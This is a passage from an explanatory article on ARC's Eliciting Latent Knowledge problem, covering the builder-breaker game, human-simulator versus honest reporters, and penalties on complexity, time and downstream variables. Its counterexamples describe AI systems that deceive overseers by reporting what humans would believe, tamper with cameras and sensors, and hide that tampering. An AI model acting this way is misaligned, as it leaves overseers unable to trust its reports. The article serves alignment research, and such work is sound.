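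Both suggestions have weaknesses. A sophisticated enough critic might be able to make a person doubt anything, so Christiano and colleagues rely on debate or amplification to keep the critic honest. Their confidence about errors therefore depends partly on their assumption about assistants. Errors would also matter less if the reporter learned from fewer examples, but some ways of speeding up learning, such as letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, could favor the human simulator.

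Yudkowsky was more worried about labeling errors. As Christiano and colleagues describe his view, he was tentatively optimistic about handling the problem in the AI of the time, but expected trouble from sufficiently powerful systems, because the best predictor of a person's labels will always model the person. Christiano and his co-authors postpone the issue because a training method that prefers the honest reporter on perfect data should also tolerate some errors. With a penalty in the loss, the honest reporter still wins if

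error rate × loss per error < λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the penalties differ by 0.01 and each copied error saves the simulator a loss of 1, then the honest reporter wins as long as fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Until someone has a penalty that favors the honest reporter, nobody can say how accurate the labels need to be.

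### When does a model "know" something?

The builder fails if the model gives an answer that it knows is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know", but they offer seven signs that together are strong evidence of knowledge. For example, suppose the vault swaps the diamond for a fake that sparkles slightly differently. The predictor forecasts this sparkle, but people don't notice it, and the reporter says the diamond is still in the room.

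| Sign that the model knew better | In this example |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the real world | It is about where the diamond is |
| The right and wrong answers are very different | The answers are "no" and "yes" |
| The thing has visible effects that people roughly understand | People know how a diamond normally looks on camera |
| The model understands how people use the relevant words | It can predict how people talk about diamonds and fakes, and it answers correctly when people can check |
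| The thing matters to the model's loss | The best prediction of the video depends on which stone is there |
| Something in the model's computation tracks the thing and lowers the loss as a result | An internal signal for the swap helps predict the sparkle |
| The model's output scores much better than it would if the wrong answer were true | Predicting the fake's sparkle would be a mistake if the real diamond were there |

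If the fake matched the diamond in every pixel, the last sign would apply less clearly, because the same video would be a good prediction whether or not the diamond had been swapped. The breaker could still use this example, since Christiano and colleagues don't claim that knowledge requires all seven signs. The builder could also argue that a model showing all seven signs didn't really know.

A commenter on ARC's announcement criticized the sign about language. Christiano and colleagues say that a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms. If someone asks, "The camera has been hacked and the diamond is in the robber's pocket. Is it really in the room?", a model could predict that people will say no just by assuming that they accept the premise. The commenter argued that this shows only that the model knows how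 people talk. A predictor that models tiny physical details might contain no answer to "Where is the diamond?" The criticism seems right about this test alone. The last three signs help because they connect the model's computation to the diamond itself, but they don't show that the model connects that computation to the word "diamond".

Judging what a model knows is harder when the model is simple. In the comments on ARC's announcement, a reader asked for an existing model whose hidden knowledge was fully understood. One commenter replied that a linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, has no hidden knowledge, but that even a three-layer network that performs only linear operations has some, and it isn't obvious what that means. The breaker avoids this difficulty by using very capable models, which beyond reasonable doubt know many things, but experimenters who work with small models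 can't do this.

### What is the correct translation?

The direct translator is supposed to set each human variable to the value that matches the predictor's view of the world. Christiano and colleagues can't say in general what functions would do this, or why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that both Bayes nets make good predictions because each corresponds to reality in some way. If f takes the predictor's variables to the reality they describe, and g takes reality to the human variables, the translation is

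human variables = g(f(predictor's variables))

This definition is not usable because nobody can write down the "reality" in the middle. A better philosophical account of it might lead to a solution to ELK. For now, the breaker only needs cases where the right translation is obvious, such as when the predictor records what is at every point in space.

Some human concepts have no clear match in an AI's model of the world. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, because something real is causing the pattern that people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should say that there was no miasma. But Christiano and his co-authors would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing counterexample,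 because the human theory is too poor to determine the right answer.

### How much extra computation is "similar"?

A solution must use a similar amount of computation to the unaligned benchmark and reach a similar loss, but Christiano and colleagues don't say how similar. They want training to need only a little more computation than the benchmark, and ideally want the extra computation to grow more slowly than the benchmark's total.

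The closest thing to a number for competitiveness appears in the comments on ARC's announcement. One reader proposed rewarding the predictor for thinking in concepts that people could recognize. Someone replied that this could make it predict worse than an unrestricted rival. The reader asked why the same objection didn't apply to every penalty that pushes training away from a human simulator that needs little compute. According to a second reply, training the reporter might take roughly 10 percent as much compute as training the predictor. If the predictor takes 100 units and the reporter 10, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120. Restricting the predictor's concepts, however, could make the whole system less capable. The reply therefore took competitiveness to mean mainly leaving the predictor's training alone.

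Without a requirement on performance, the builder could easily avoid the problem. ARC suggested in the same comments that developers willing to lose capability could train a model to predict what people would predict, and improve those predictions with AI assistants. The system would have no superhuman knowledge to hide, but it would lack the abilities that made the predictor useful.

The exact limit on computation matters much less. If the builder may use ten times the benchmark's computation, the breaker can describe a world where teaching people everything the predictor knows takes a hundred times as much, and can raise that figure if the builder is allowed a thousand times. Someone replying in the comments on ARC's announcement guessed that finding a solution with an enormous but fixed limit on extra time would be about as hard as finding one limited to ten times the benchmark, because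 most realistic slowdowns can become arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Removing the limit altogether would make a difference, because the breaker could no longer object that teaching people takes too much computation. ARC suspected that this strategy would fail anyway, but said that the counterexamples would be stranger and less clear.

### Why clear failures are enough for now

A breaker can defeat a strategy without defining knowledge or translation, because one obvious failure is enough. For example, the vault might remove the diamond and report to the owner that it is still there. Christiano and colleagues say that every approach they know of fails at least this clearly.

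They apply the same standard to strange cases. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. An AI that attributes the answer to chance has done nothing clearly wrong, because people don't expect further explanation. Now suppose Alice asks for the capital of France. The machines have replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers such facts, and they make him say "Paris". An AI that says Bob answered from what he learned at school is clearly wrong, even if no human understands the machines.

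If the wording of a question is in doubt, the breaker can't claim a clear failure, because a wrong answer might only show that the model misunderstood the question. A commenter on ARC's announcement imagined two worlds with identical training data. The question "Is there a diamond in the room?" is about the diamond in one world and about whether the speaker believes there is a diamond in the other. The reply was that ARC would want a different answer in each world, but that it generally assumes people can word questions clearly enough to rule out such confusion.

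If a strategy survived every clear counterexample, the players would be left with cases in which reasonable people disagree about what the model knew. Christiano and colleagues would consider that significant progress, and they think such a strategy might already be good enough to deploy AI safely. They hope that if AI can keep people safe and give them time, people can settle the hard questions later. But the builder would need a firmer account of knowledge to show that the strategy always works, because that means showing that none of the disputed cases is a failure. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition until someone solves the problem, and until then human judgment decides who wins.

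## How detailed must the breaker's failing world be?

The breaker has to give the people judging a round enough detail to decide it. Christiano and colleagues ask the breaker to specify how the predictor works inside, how people answer questions, and which bad reporter the strategy could produce. The breaker can leave almost everything else unspecified, such as who is president in 2024.

The predictor's workings matter because the reporter takes them as input, so nobody can say what an honest reporter would do until the breaker describes them. The way people answer questions determines both the labels and what a human simulator would imitate.

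Even these three things can be described loosely. Drawing a random scene from a Bayes net is easy, but working backward from a video to its causes can be extremely hard, and Christiano and colleagues don't say how the predictor does it. The reader can imagine that it lists every possible world and computes each one's probability. Christiano and colleagues also give everyone the same Bayes net. The human simulator fits the labels with or without these shortcuts, so the builder gains nothing by challenging them.

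### Why the world need not be likely

Christiano and colleagues expect a real network to reason through a mixture of shortcuts, correlations, deductions and learning inside the model, rather than by inference in one large Bayes net. But the worst-case standard only requires a test case to be possible, and they see nothing logically inconsistent or physically impossible in the Bayes net case.

Other replies rely less on the worst-case standard. A messy predictor will probably do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time. It would also be strange if a reporter stayed honest with a messy predictor but had to lie when the predictor was tidy. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that he hasn't seen an alignment scheme that needs complexity to work. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a convenient property, such as a neuron that people can understand,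 but less likely to have that property in every part.

Messiness could still delay a failure. In a caricature from Christiano and colleagues, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to 10^9 parameters might keep working in a messy AI with up to 10^12, because most of those parameters don't belong to a single model of the world. This factor of 1,000 doesn't count in the game, although it would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to deploy a system.

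The Bayes net is also only one test case. ARC says its training strategies don't depend on it, and that it also considers predictors that deduce conclusions from premises generated by a neural network. The breaker can describe that kind of world very exactly by specifying the formal language and the order in which the predictor searches for proofs. A breaker who can't defeat a strategy in the Bayes-net world can therefore try a different kind of predictor.

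### What the builder may ask

The builder can ask for more detail wherever the breaker's story seems underspecified. For example, the test case models human learning as replacing one Bayes net with another. If a builder thinks this omits something important about how people learn, Christiano and colleagues allow the builder to name the missing property and demand a test case that includes it.

Christiano does this to his own stories. In *My research methodology* he starts with an AI that hacks the cameras and asks how. Perhaps it changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Such details can expose a contradiction. In another of his stories, an AI predicts everything, including human behavior, by simulating atoms. Christiano noticed that this is impossible when the simulated world contains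 the computer running the simulation. He repaired the story by letting the AI use rougher methods for parts of the world, while still thinking in terms that are more fine-grained than human ones or simply alien. The contradiction brought only what he calls a temporary sigh of relief, because the original difficulty came back in the repaired story.

A breaker who only answers "no" is harder to catch in a contradiction. Suppose the breaker claims that gradient descent has learned a fact that people can't learn by doing science. The builder asks whether people could discover it with a certain experiment, or by having an AI assistant inspect the network, and the breaker says "no" each time. Christiano and colleagues admit they don't see how the builder would find a contradiction in these answers.

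One reason is that each "no" means a method would take too many resources, and this can be true of every method without contradiction. It is also plausible. Christiano and colleagues compare training a stronger version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more resources.

Without a general argument that science can keep up with gradient descent, the builder has to rely on something the breaker has already conceded. If the breaker has agreed that inspecting a network takes few resources and reveals what any internal signal tracks, they would contradict themselves by later answering "no" about a fact that such a signal tracks. A breaker who concedes nothing avoids this contradiction but also adds no detail to the world, so the judges can rely only on their sense of what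 is plausible.

### A world written in code

Christiano and colleagues wrote one test case, set in the Game of Life, far more exactly than the rest, to show that their arguments still hold when stated more precisely. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A two-by-two square of live cells never changes, because each has three live neighbors. A row of three live cells flips between horizontal and vertical, because the end cells die and the cells on either side of the middle one come alive.

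The people in this world can't see cells. They see only the number of live cells in each block of 1000 by 1000, and they think in terms of objects:

| Object | Number of cells | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically |

They have two more categories, Active and Stable, for anything they find confusing. They also know some odds. For example, an Active patch turns into an A on 5 percent of steps and into a B on 3 percent.

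The predictor considers complete histories of the grid that obey the rules. It discards those whose counts don't match the observations, rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one, and uses them to predict the next counts. People do the same with histories of objects. When someone asks how likely it is that an object is at a given place and time, the two reporters compute

direct translator = Σ_c p(c) × [c has the object's cell pattern there]

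human simulator = Σ_c p(c) × Σ_h q(h | counts in c) × [h has the object there]

Here c is a history of cells, and p(c) is the probability the predictor assigns to c. h is a history of objects, and q is the probability a person would assign to h after seeing the counts. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

The example doesn't include training data or a question on which the reporters disagree, but a breaker could add such a question. In the Game of Life, a small T made of four live cells settles into four rows of three, which people in this world would call four Bs. The number of live cells then stays at 12. People treat Active patches as random, so they would find three As or one Stable lump more likely and would say that the block probably contains no B. The predictor applies the exact rules, so if the earlier counts fit only the T, it infers that the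 Bs are there, and the direct translator reports them.

### Why translation could cost more

The example is meant to show that the direct translator can be both longer to describe and slower to run than the human simulator. Let n be the number of cells in an object's pattern. The argument about description length has four steps:

1. Code that reads the counts, or checks whether a pattern or object is present, is short. (Assumed)
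2. The translator has to store every object's pattern, so its length grows in proportion to n. (True if the patterns have no shorter description)
3. The simulator has to store how objects behave, and the length of this grows more slowly than n. (Assumed)
4. For large enough n, the translator is therefore longer. (Follows from the other three)

The third step is plausible because people can describe an object by a few numbers, such as its size and speed, and writing a size of n takes only about log₂ n bits. The table uses invented numbers. It assumes five objects, one bit for each cell of a pattern, and a simulator that needs 10,000 bits for human reasoning plus 50 log₂ n bits for the numbers that grow.

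| Cells per object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 10,332 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,498 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,664 |

With these numbers, the translator becomes longer at about 2,110 cells per object. A builder could attack the second step by arguing that if a large object consists of repeating parts, the translator can store a short recipe for it instead of every cell. The breaker then needs objects that have no short recipe but still behave simply enough for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues don't give an example of such an object.

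The argument about running time is similar. The translator must compare every cell of the pattern with the grid, which takes about n steps per history. For the simulator, Christiano and colleagues assume that people see the world more coarsely as objects get larger. If the blocks grow along with the objects, people have no more counts to reason about than before. They also assume that looking up an object's pattern, checking a history of objects, and reading the counts from a history of cells take little computation.

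The assumption about counts doesn't fit the example's world, because counting the live cells in a 1000 by 1000 block means looking at a million cells, and coarser blocks have even more. In another invented example, human reasoning takes a million steps per history and a block has only as many cells as one object.

| Cells per object | Translator (steps) | Simulator, counts free | Simulator, has to count |
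|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 101,000,000 |

The simulator is faster only in the last row, and only if it doesn't have to compute the counts itself. The breaker can arrange this. The predictor already computes the counts for every history to decide which histories to discard, so the simulator can reuse those counts.

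The example also doesn't specify where the predictor is, and this gap is harder to fill. The predictor tracks the history of the whole grid, so if it is itself a pattern in the grid, it has to simulate a world that contains it. Christiano found the same contradiction in his story about atoms. His fix would probably work here too, but then the predictor would no longer follow the simple procedure in the code.

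### Worlds that defeat better sensors

Most failing worlds are much less exact than this one. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several in a few sentences each, in reply to researchers who wanted to give people better evidence.

One proposal was to install extra sensors that the predictor never has to predict, and show their readings to the people who label the data. The breaker replies with a human simulator that predicts all the readings and works out what a person would conclude from them. The AI might notice the extra sensors, or guess where they are from what their owner did in the past. If it isn't sure whether a sensor exists, it can include that sensor's reading anyway.

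Another strategy was to train a model that takes a description of any sensor and predicts what it would show. People could then look at predicted readings from many sensors that nobody had built. But every sensor in the training data was real. If the model can distinguish real sensors from imaginary ones, it may treat the description of an imaginary sensor as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict accordingly.

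Better readings might not help, because the AI could have secretly built tiny machines that replace everything in the room with fakes. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. Alignment Research Center considers it more realistic that the AI would search for sensors and tamper with any it found. A hypothetical sensor would then also have shown a false picture, so predicting that picture might be the correct answer.

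People could also run experiments afterwards, such as x-raying the room. The breaker can suppose that the AI has tampered with whatever would carry out or record the experiment. The builder might reply that the AI needs working sensors itself. But the AI may have built other tools or copies of itself, or it may hide the information it needs in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video.

A further problem with experiments suggested by an AI is that the experiment itself could do the tampering. The builder could count the steps needed to make something look wrong, hoping that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. The Alignment Research Center replies by supposing that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. A 200-step attempt then takes 10 steps to undo, so the test catches it. Undoing 1,100 steps of tampering takes 100 steps, which the post describes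 as more than tampering from scratch. That is wrong by the post's own formula, since even the shortest attempt takes 100 steps. The counterexample does work with larger numbers. Undoing 3,100 steps of tampering takes 300 steps, so the room looks safer than an untouched one where a 200-step attempt is possible.

The last proposal was to look for plans that resemble ones with visible tampering. An AI that feeds the camera a false picture could presumably have fed it an absurd one by changing a few steps. The breaker's AI prevents this by computing a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions and installing a device that cuts its own power if its actions don't match the hash. Changing even one action, such as the 34,279th, then leads to no tampering, so there is no similar plan in which people would see something wrong.

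These stories are specific only about what each proposal relies on, such as the existence of a revealing experiment. They contain no code or explanation of how the tiny machines work.

### Can one world have all nine features?

ARC listed nine features of a hard world when it announced its prize contest, as the bar for entries. A world may combine all of them:

1. Translating from the predictor's Bayes net to the human one can be arbitrarily complex to specify.
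2. The human net is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large margin.
3. The predictor's net is arbitrarily large and each human concept depends on a fixed share of it, so translation takes arbitrarily much computation.
4. The human simulator can reason well enough to match the translator's answers with far less computation.
5. The model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it knows what is true.
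6. The predictor's net has a short description, simpler than the human net by an arbitrarily large margin.
7. Some plans involve tampering that the predictor foresees but people don't find suspicious.
8. After tampering, there may be no further action that would reveal it.
9. Some plans for hidden tampering have nothing recognizably in common with plans for visible tampering.

The builder can win by showing that some of these features are impossible or can't occur together. The second and sixth are compatible because they use "simple" in different senses. The second refers to the net's size when written out in full, and the sixth to the length of its shortest description. For example, the Game of Life has three short rules, but a grid that follows them can have any number of cells.

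"Arbitrarily" describes a family of worlds rather than a single one, and the breaker picks a world with a large enough gap after seeing the strategy. Christiano and colleagues note that the physical world has only finite complexity, so translation can't keep getting harder forever. If a builder could prove a limit on the gap across all possible worlds, a strategy might be able to exploit that limit. The fourth feature also might not hold, since ARC can't rule out a trick for generating questions that are hard for the human simulator.

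The sixth feature is the most doubtful. A good predictor must encode how the world starts out as well as the laws it follows. For example, it must encode that a room is likely to contain people, along with everything it has learned about human psychology. If the laws take 1,000 bits to describe and the people take a million, the predictor takes 1,001,000 bits. That is more than the human net takes, so the sixth feature fails.

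Christiano and colleagues doubt that this helps the builder. They use the sixth feature against penalties that favor a reporter containing information about the predictor. Both reporters contain a full account of how people answer questions, so both get the same credit for the million bits, and only the 1,000 bits of laws could separate them. The predictor might also start from simpler conditions in which people evolve, though that would raise the separate problem of models that contain their own learning processes. They say the question isn't completely settled. The Game of Life code doesn't settle it either, because the function that should describe the grid's starting state contains only a comment.

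## Which penalty terms could be defeated without an exact formula?

Christiano and his co-authors tried five penalties on the reporter, adding each one, weighted by λ, to the answer loss. Their shared pseudocode leaves the penalty function blank, with a comment that each proposal will fill it in differently. They assume that when two reporters answer the training questions equally well, training will find the one with the smaller average penalty.

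The builder needs a term like this because answers alone can't separate the two reporters. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They model the world as a graph of causes and effects in which an evaluator rewards an AI's answers. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy could produce any AI that earns the most reward in training, it could produce one that simulates the evaluator.

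This conclusion is close to the assumption, so the theorem adds little evidence that ELK is hard. It does show that a penalty has to favor one top-scoring AI over another for some reason besides its answers. But Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so nothing needs translating. A builder therefore can't use the theorem to predict which reporter a given penalty would favor.

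### Penalizing complexity

The builder penalizes complexity in the hope that rules for finding human concepts in the predictor's net are simpler than a whole human model.

In the pseudocode, the penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters (the squared L2 norm). Christiano and colleagues warn in a footnote that this is probably not the most realistic choice, and that a builder would have to apply it carefully, with attention to the architecture. The architecture matters because networks that compute the same function can have different penalties. For example, a single weight of 4 multiplies its input by 4 and has a penalty of 4² = 16, while two layers with a weight of 2 each do the same with a penalty of 2² + 2² = 8.

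The builder could instead use early stopping, or weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step. Christiano and colleagues didn't choose between these options because they thought one counterexample would defeat essentially all of them. The breaker keeps the human model fixed and makes the predictor larger. For a complexity measure C and a predictor of size n:

C(simulator) ≤ K

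C(translator) = T(n), which grows without limit

so T(n) > K, and λ × T(n) > λ × K, for every large enough n

K covers the human model, the method of inference and the instructions for reading the video. It doesn't depend on n, because a larger predictor still outputs the same kind of video. The breaker can make T(n) grow by putting more layers of abstraction between the two nets. In Christiano and colleagues' example, someone asks how many people are in the room, and the predictor represents the room in terms of rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields. Each step down that list can make the translation longer.

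The builder may reply by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. A translator that only has to find diamonds needs very few concepts, while the simulator described so far still needs the whole human model. One trustworthy narrow reporter would also help train a general reporter, which would have to agree with it.

The table uses invented numbers. K is 11 million bits, and each layer adds 2 million bits to a general translator and 20,000 bits to one that only finds diamonds.

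| Layers | General translator (bits) | Diamond translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million | 100,000 | 11 million |
| 6 | 12 million | 120,000 | 11 million |
| 600 | 1.2 billion | 12 million | 11 million |

Narrowing the question lets the builder handle 100 times as many layers, which could be valuable in practice, but it doesn't help in the worst case because the breaker can add more layers. Physics doesn't have 600 layers, but Christiano and colleagues expect other kinds of mismatch to have the same effect, and ARC's list of hard features allows arbitrarily severe mismatches.

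The builder could also try to raise K by teaching people more, so that a simulator has to contain a more complicated human model. A commenter on ARC's announcement of the ELK report discussed this and thought there might be a fixed upper bound on the complexity of the best understanding people can reach by doing science. If there is, the breaker can choose a predictor whose translator is more complex than that bound.

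The translator can be much simpler than the predictor and still be far more complex than the human model. If the predictor is a million times as complex as the human model, a translator a thousandth as complex as the predictor is still a thousand times as complex as the human model. The counterexample therefore defeats the penalty without showing that an honest reporter would be impractical to train.

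### Why the formula makes no difference

Suppose the builder measures complexity by the length of the reporter's description in some programming language. Fewer than 2^(K+1) reporters have a description of K bits or less. If there are infinitely many possible predictors and each needs a different translator, only finitely many of those translators can be described in K bits or less. The breaker picks a predictor whose translator needs more. Changing the language would change K and which translators are short, but it couldn't make all of them short.

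Defeating the squared L2 norm also requires assuming that parameters have limited precision. With unlimited precision, a single parameter between 0 and 1 could store an entire translator in its digits and add at most 1 to the penalty. Real networks round their parameters, so every nonzero parameter adds at least some minimum amount. The breaker can then raise the penalty by choosing translators that need more and more nonzero parameters.

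### Penalizing computation time

The simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one simple question, while the translator might only have to look it up. So the builder can penalize slow reporters or limit how much computation they do.

The pseudocode reads a clock before and after the reporter answers and returns the difference. Christiano and colleagues note that this works only if the parameters control how long the reporter takes. In practice, a builder would calculate the time from the architecture and the input, which gives gradient descent a differentiable quantity.

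At first, the breaker seems able to use the same counterexample. If the predictor's net has 10^13 nodes, the translator may have to read many of them to answer almost any question, which is slow even if each node takes little work. The breaker's Game of Life world had the same feature. If the simulator's running time were constant, a large enough predictor would make the translator slower than the simulator.

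But the simulator can't do exact inference, and it takes longer on harder questions. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow as the predictor improves. Which reporter is faster therefore depends on the training questions, which the builder hasn't specified.

In an invented example, a trusted operator sets 40 hidden switches in a vault and labels the footage. A simulator limited to human concepts has to try all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) combinations to work out what the operator did. The predictor has learned that each switch causes a faint flicker in the footage, so it already represents the settings.

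Suppose the translator takes a billion steps per question, while the simulator takes 1.1 trillion on questions about the switches and a million on all others. One training question in 100 is about the switches. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and the penalty is the average number of steps per question, in billions.

| Reporter | Wrong answers | Average steps | Total loss, λ = 0.1 | Total loss, λ = 0.001 |
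|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0% | 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Simulator that tries every combination | 0% | 11 billion | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| Simulator that skips switch questions | 1% | 1 million | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| Simulator with a rule for reading flickers | 0% | 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The translator beats the simulator that tries every combination, but at λ = 0.1 it loses to one that gets the switch questions wrong to save time. The builder can fix this with a smaller λ. The simulator in the last row is harder to beat because one extra rule makes it both fast and correct in training, and it can still repeat human mistakes about everything else. Christiano and colleagues make the same point in requiring direct translation to save time more efficiently than other changes to the simulator. The builder would need questions so varied that adding a rule for each trick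 incurs a larger penalty than translating.

The predictor must also have solved the questions. An encrypted message that neither reporter can decrypt doesn't help the translator, because the simulator can stop immediately and score just as well. So the breaker counters the time penalty by supposing that the inference problems in training are not too hard.

### Why the time penalty offers more hope

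Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much more hopeful for the builder than the earlier ones, because better training questions might defeat it. In the switch example, each extra switch doubles the number of combinations to try. If the breaker makes the translator a million times slower, the builder can offset this by adding 20 switches, since 2^20 is about a million.

The commenter on ARC's announcement who suggested a limit on human understanding gave two reasons to prefer time penalties. First, it seemed plausible that builders could keep producing computationally harder questions, but less clear that they could keep making the human model more complex. Second, the reporter needs relatively few high-quality examples, so the builder can use a great deal of computation on each. If the predictor trains on a billion examples and the reporter on 10,000, using 10,000 times as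 much computation on each reporter example adds only 10 percent to the total. Giving AI assistants many extra parameters of their own would generally make training require much more computation. The commenter didn't hold these views strongly and didn't consider the two penalties different in kind.

The builder may also be able to settle for less than a fully honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues would be happy to show that direct translation is useful enough for the fastest reporter to contain it, even if that reporter sometimes does something else. They think this would solve the hardest part of the problem, because they would have a question to which direct translation is the answer. Someone would still have to separate the direct translator from the shortcuts that the reporter also uses.

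If a time penalty is strong enough, though, the fastest reporter may be one that stores the training answers in a table. Finding one of 10,000 entries in a sorted table takes at most 14 comparisons, but the table contains no answers to new questions. The builder could exclude the table by also penalizing complexity, but then the breaker can again make the translator arbitrarily complex. The result would depend on how the builder weighs complexity against speed.

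The outcome would also depend on whether the builder measures time by the steps taken for each question or by all the logic gates in a circuit that does the same job. The table takes very few steps, but its circuit needs many gates because every stored answer needs some.

### When can the builder leave out a detail?

The two penalties suggest that the builder can leave out a detail if the breaker has a counterexample for every way of filling it in. The breaker can defeat the complexity penalty without knowing the value of λ, how complexity is measured, or how many reporters the builder will train.

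The breaker may still need a different world for each language the builder chooses. For any one predictor, the builder could invent a programming language in which the predictor's translator is a single command, and a penalty based on that language would favor honesty in that world. The breaker then chooses a larger predictor. The builder can prolong the argument by changing languages, but any language the builder finally commits to has some finite K, which the breaker knows how to exceed. If the builder offers a fixed list of languages, one sufficiently complex world can defeat the whole list.

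ARC's *ELK prize results* applied similar reasoning to rewards for reporters whose answers vary more. Such a reward might favor the direct translator, which gives different answers in situations that look identical to a person. The builder could measure variety by how hard the answers are to predict, or by how much they change when the predictor's state changes. Under any such measure, the human simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary without becoming honest, so the breaker can defeat the proposal before the builder specifies an exact measure.

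The time penalty doesn't pass the test, because the breaker's argument works for some sets of training questions but nobody has shown that it works for all of them. The builder hasn't won either, because nobody has produced a dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage. Christiano and colleagues left this for further research. Their other three penalties depend on more than the reporter's own size or speed (for example, on which of the predictor's variables it reads), so the builder had to specify more before the breaker could respond.

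## Which penalty terms had to be written out as algorithms first?

Christiano and colleagues wrote pseudocode for each of the three remaining penalties, to fit into the same loss as before. One penalty depends on which of the predictor's variables the reporter reads, another on whether the reporter would work with a different predictor, and the third on how consistent the reporter's answers to many inputs are with one another. Writing the pseudocode revealed problems that were not apparent from the verbal descriptions.

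### Penalizing dependence on "downstream" variables

Suppose the predictor computes events roughly in the order they happen and produces the video last. One variable is downstream of another if the predictor computes it later, so the predicted video is the most downstream variable. The human simulator has to read that video, while the direct translator reads only the variables that describe the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. The builder can therefore let the reporter read any of the predictor's variables and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce the ones it reads. Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring heads on early layers.

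In one example, a robber tampers with the camera by putting up a fake screen and steals the diamond, and the screen rips long after the robber has left. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the theft happens at minute 20, the screen rips at minute 90, and the predictor does one unit of work per minute of events. The translator can answer "no" after 20 units, but the human simulator has to continue to minute 90 to find out whether a person would notice anything.

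Stated this way, the penalty has a loophole. A reporter with unlimited time could read only the predictor's inputs, which are as far upstream as possible, and redo the predictor's work itself. The builder has to charge for that work too:

cost of an answer = predictor's work on the variables read + reporter's own work

The pseudocode turns this sum into a single quantity. The predictor samples its account of events, z, one variable at a time, using one random number for each. With these random numbers (the noise, written ε), one can rebuild any part of z by rerunning part of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give the reporter ε instead of z and penalize only its running time. A reporter that uses a downstream variable has to recompute the variables upstream of it, which adds to the running time and therefore to the penalty.

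A reader of ARC's contest announcement noticed that the reporter in this code had nothing to learn from, because it received the question and the noise but not the first part of the video or the actions. Fresh random numbers, the reader said, would have worked just as well. ARC first replied that the noise isn't independent of the situation, because feeding it into the predictor reproduces the situation. This would be right for a predictor that generates everything from scratch, which ARC then said was the setting it had in mind. The predictor in the ELK report generates only what happens next, so ARC agreed that the reporter also needs the earlier video and the actions.

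The ELK report's code now passes both to the reporter when it answers a question. But the function that measures running time still calls the reporter with z, which that function never receives. A larger gap is that in training, z comes from q, which the reporter can't rerun without the second part of the video. Giving it the video would hand the human simulator exactly what the penalty is meant to make slow to compute. The builder could instead work backward from z to the noise that would make the predictor's forecast produce the same z. This would fit ARC's description of the noise, but the code has no such step.

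### Knowing what people will believe first

The breaker can defeat this penalty without waiting for the builder to repair the code. If every additional variable is very expensive, the cheapest reporter reads from the beginning and stops once more thinking isn't worth the cost. It also pays to search hard for an argument that settles the answer early. Christiano and colleagues compare two rules for stopping:

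- **Honest rule:** answer "yes" after finding an argument that the diamond will be in the room.
- **Bad rule:** answer "yes" after finding an argument that the diamond will be in the room or that the human will believe it is.

Anything that satisfies the honest rule also satisfies the bad one, so a reporter with the bad rule can stop at least as early. If that reporter sometimes stops earlier in training and still answers correctly, the penalty favors it.

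Suppose a robber takes control of the camera at minute 10, so that it will always show the diamond as safe. The robber is competent and will steal the diamond at minute 20 only if nobody can detect the theft. At minute 10 the predictor can't yet predict whether the theft will happen, but it can predict that no human will believe the diamond is gone. The bad reporter stops there and reports that the diamond is in the room, while the honest reporter continues to minute 20. Christiano and colleagues note that the vault itself could tamper with the camera in the same way, so the example doesn't depend on a robber.

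Another reader objected that this counterexample seemed to need tampering in the training data, because otherwise the bad rule would have no advantage there. ARC agreed that the training data should contain no tampering, admitted that the ELK report gave no example of the bad rule helping, and supplied one in its reply. Suppose that whenever the diamond is in the room at time T, then at time T+1 either it is still there or something has happened that leaves people unsure. People label only the cases they are confident about, so the unclear cases are left out of the training data. A reporter that has already computed that the diamond is there at T can therefore answer "yes" about T+1 without further computation, and its answer is never marked wrong in training.

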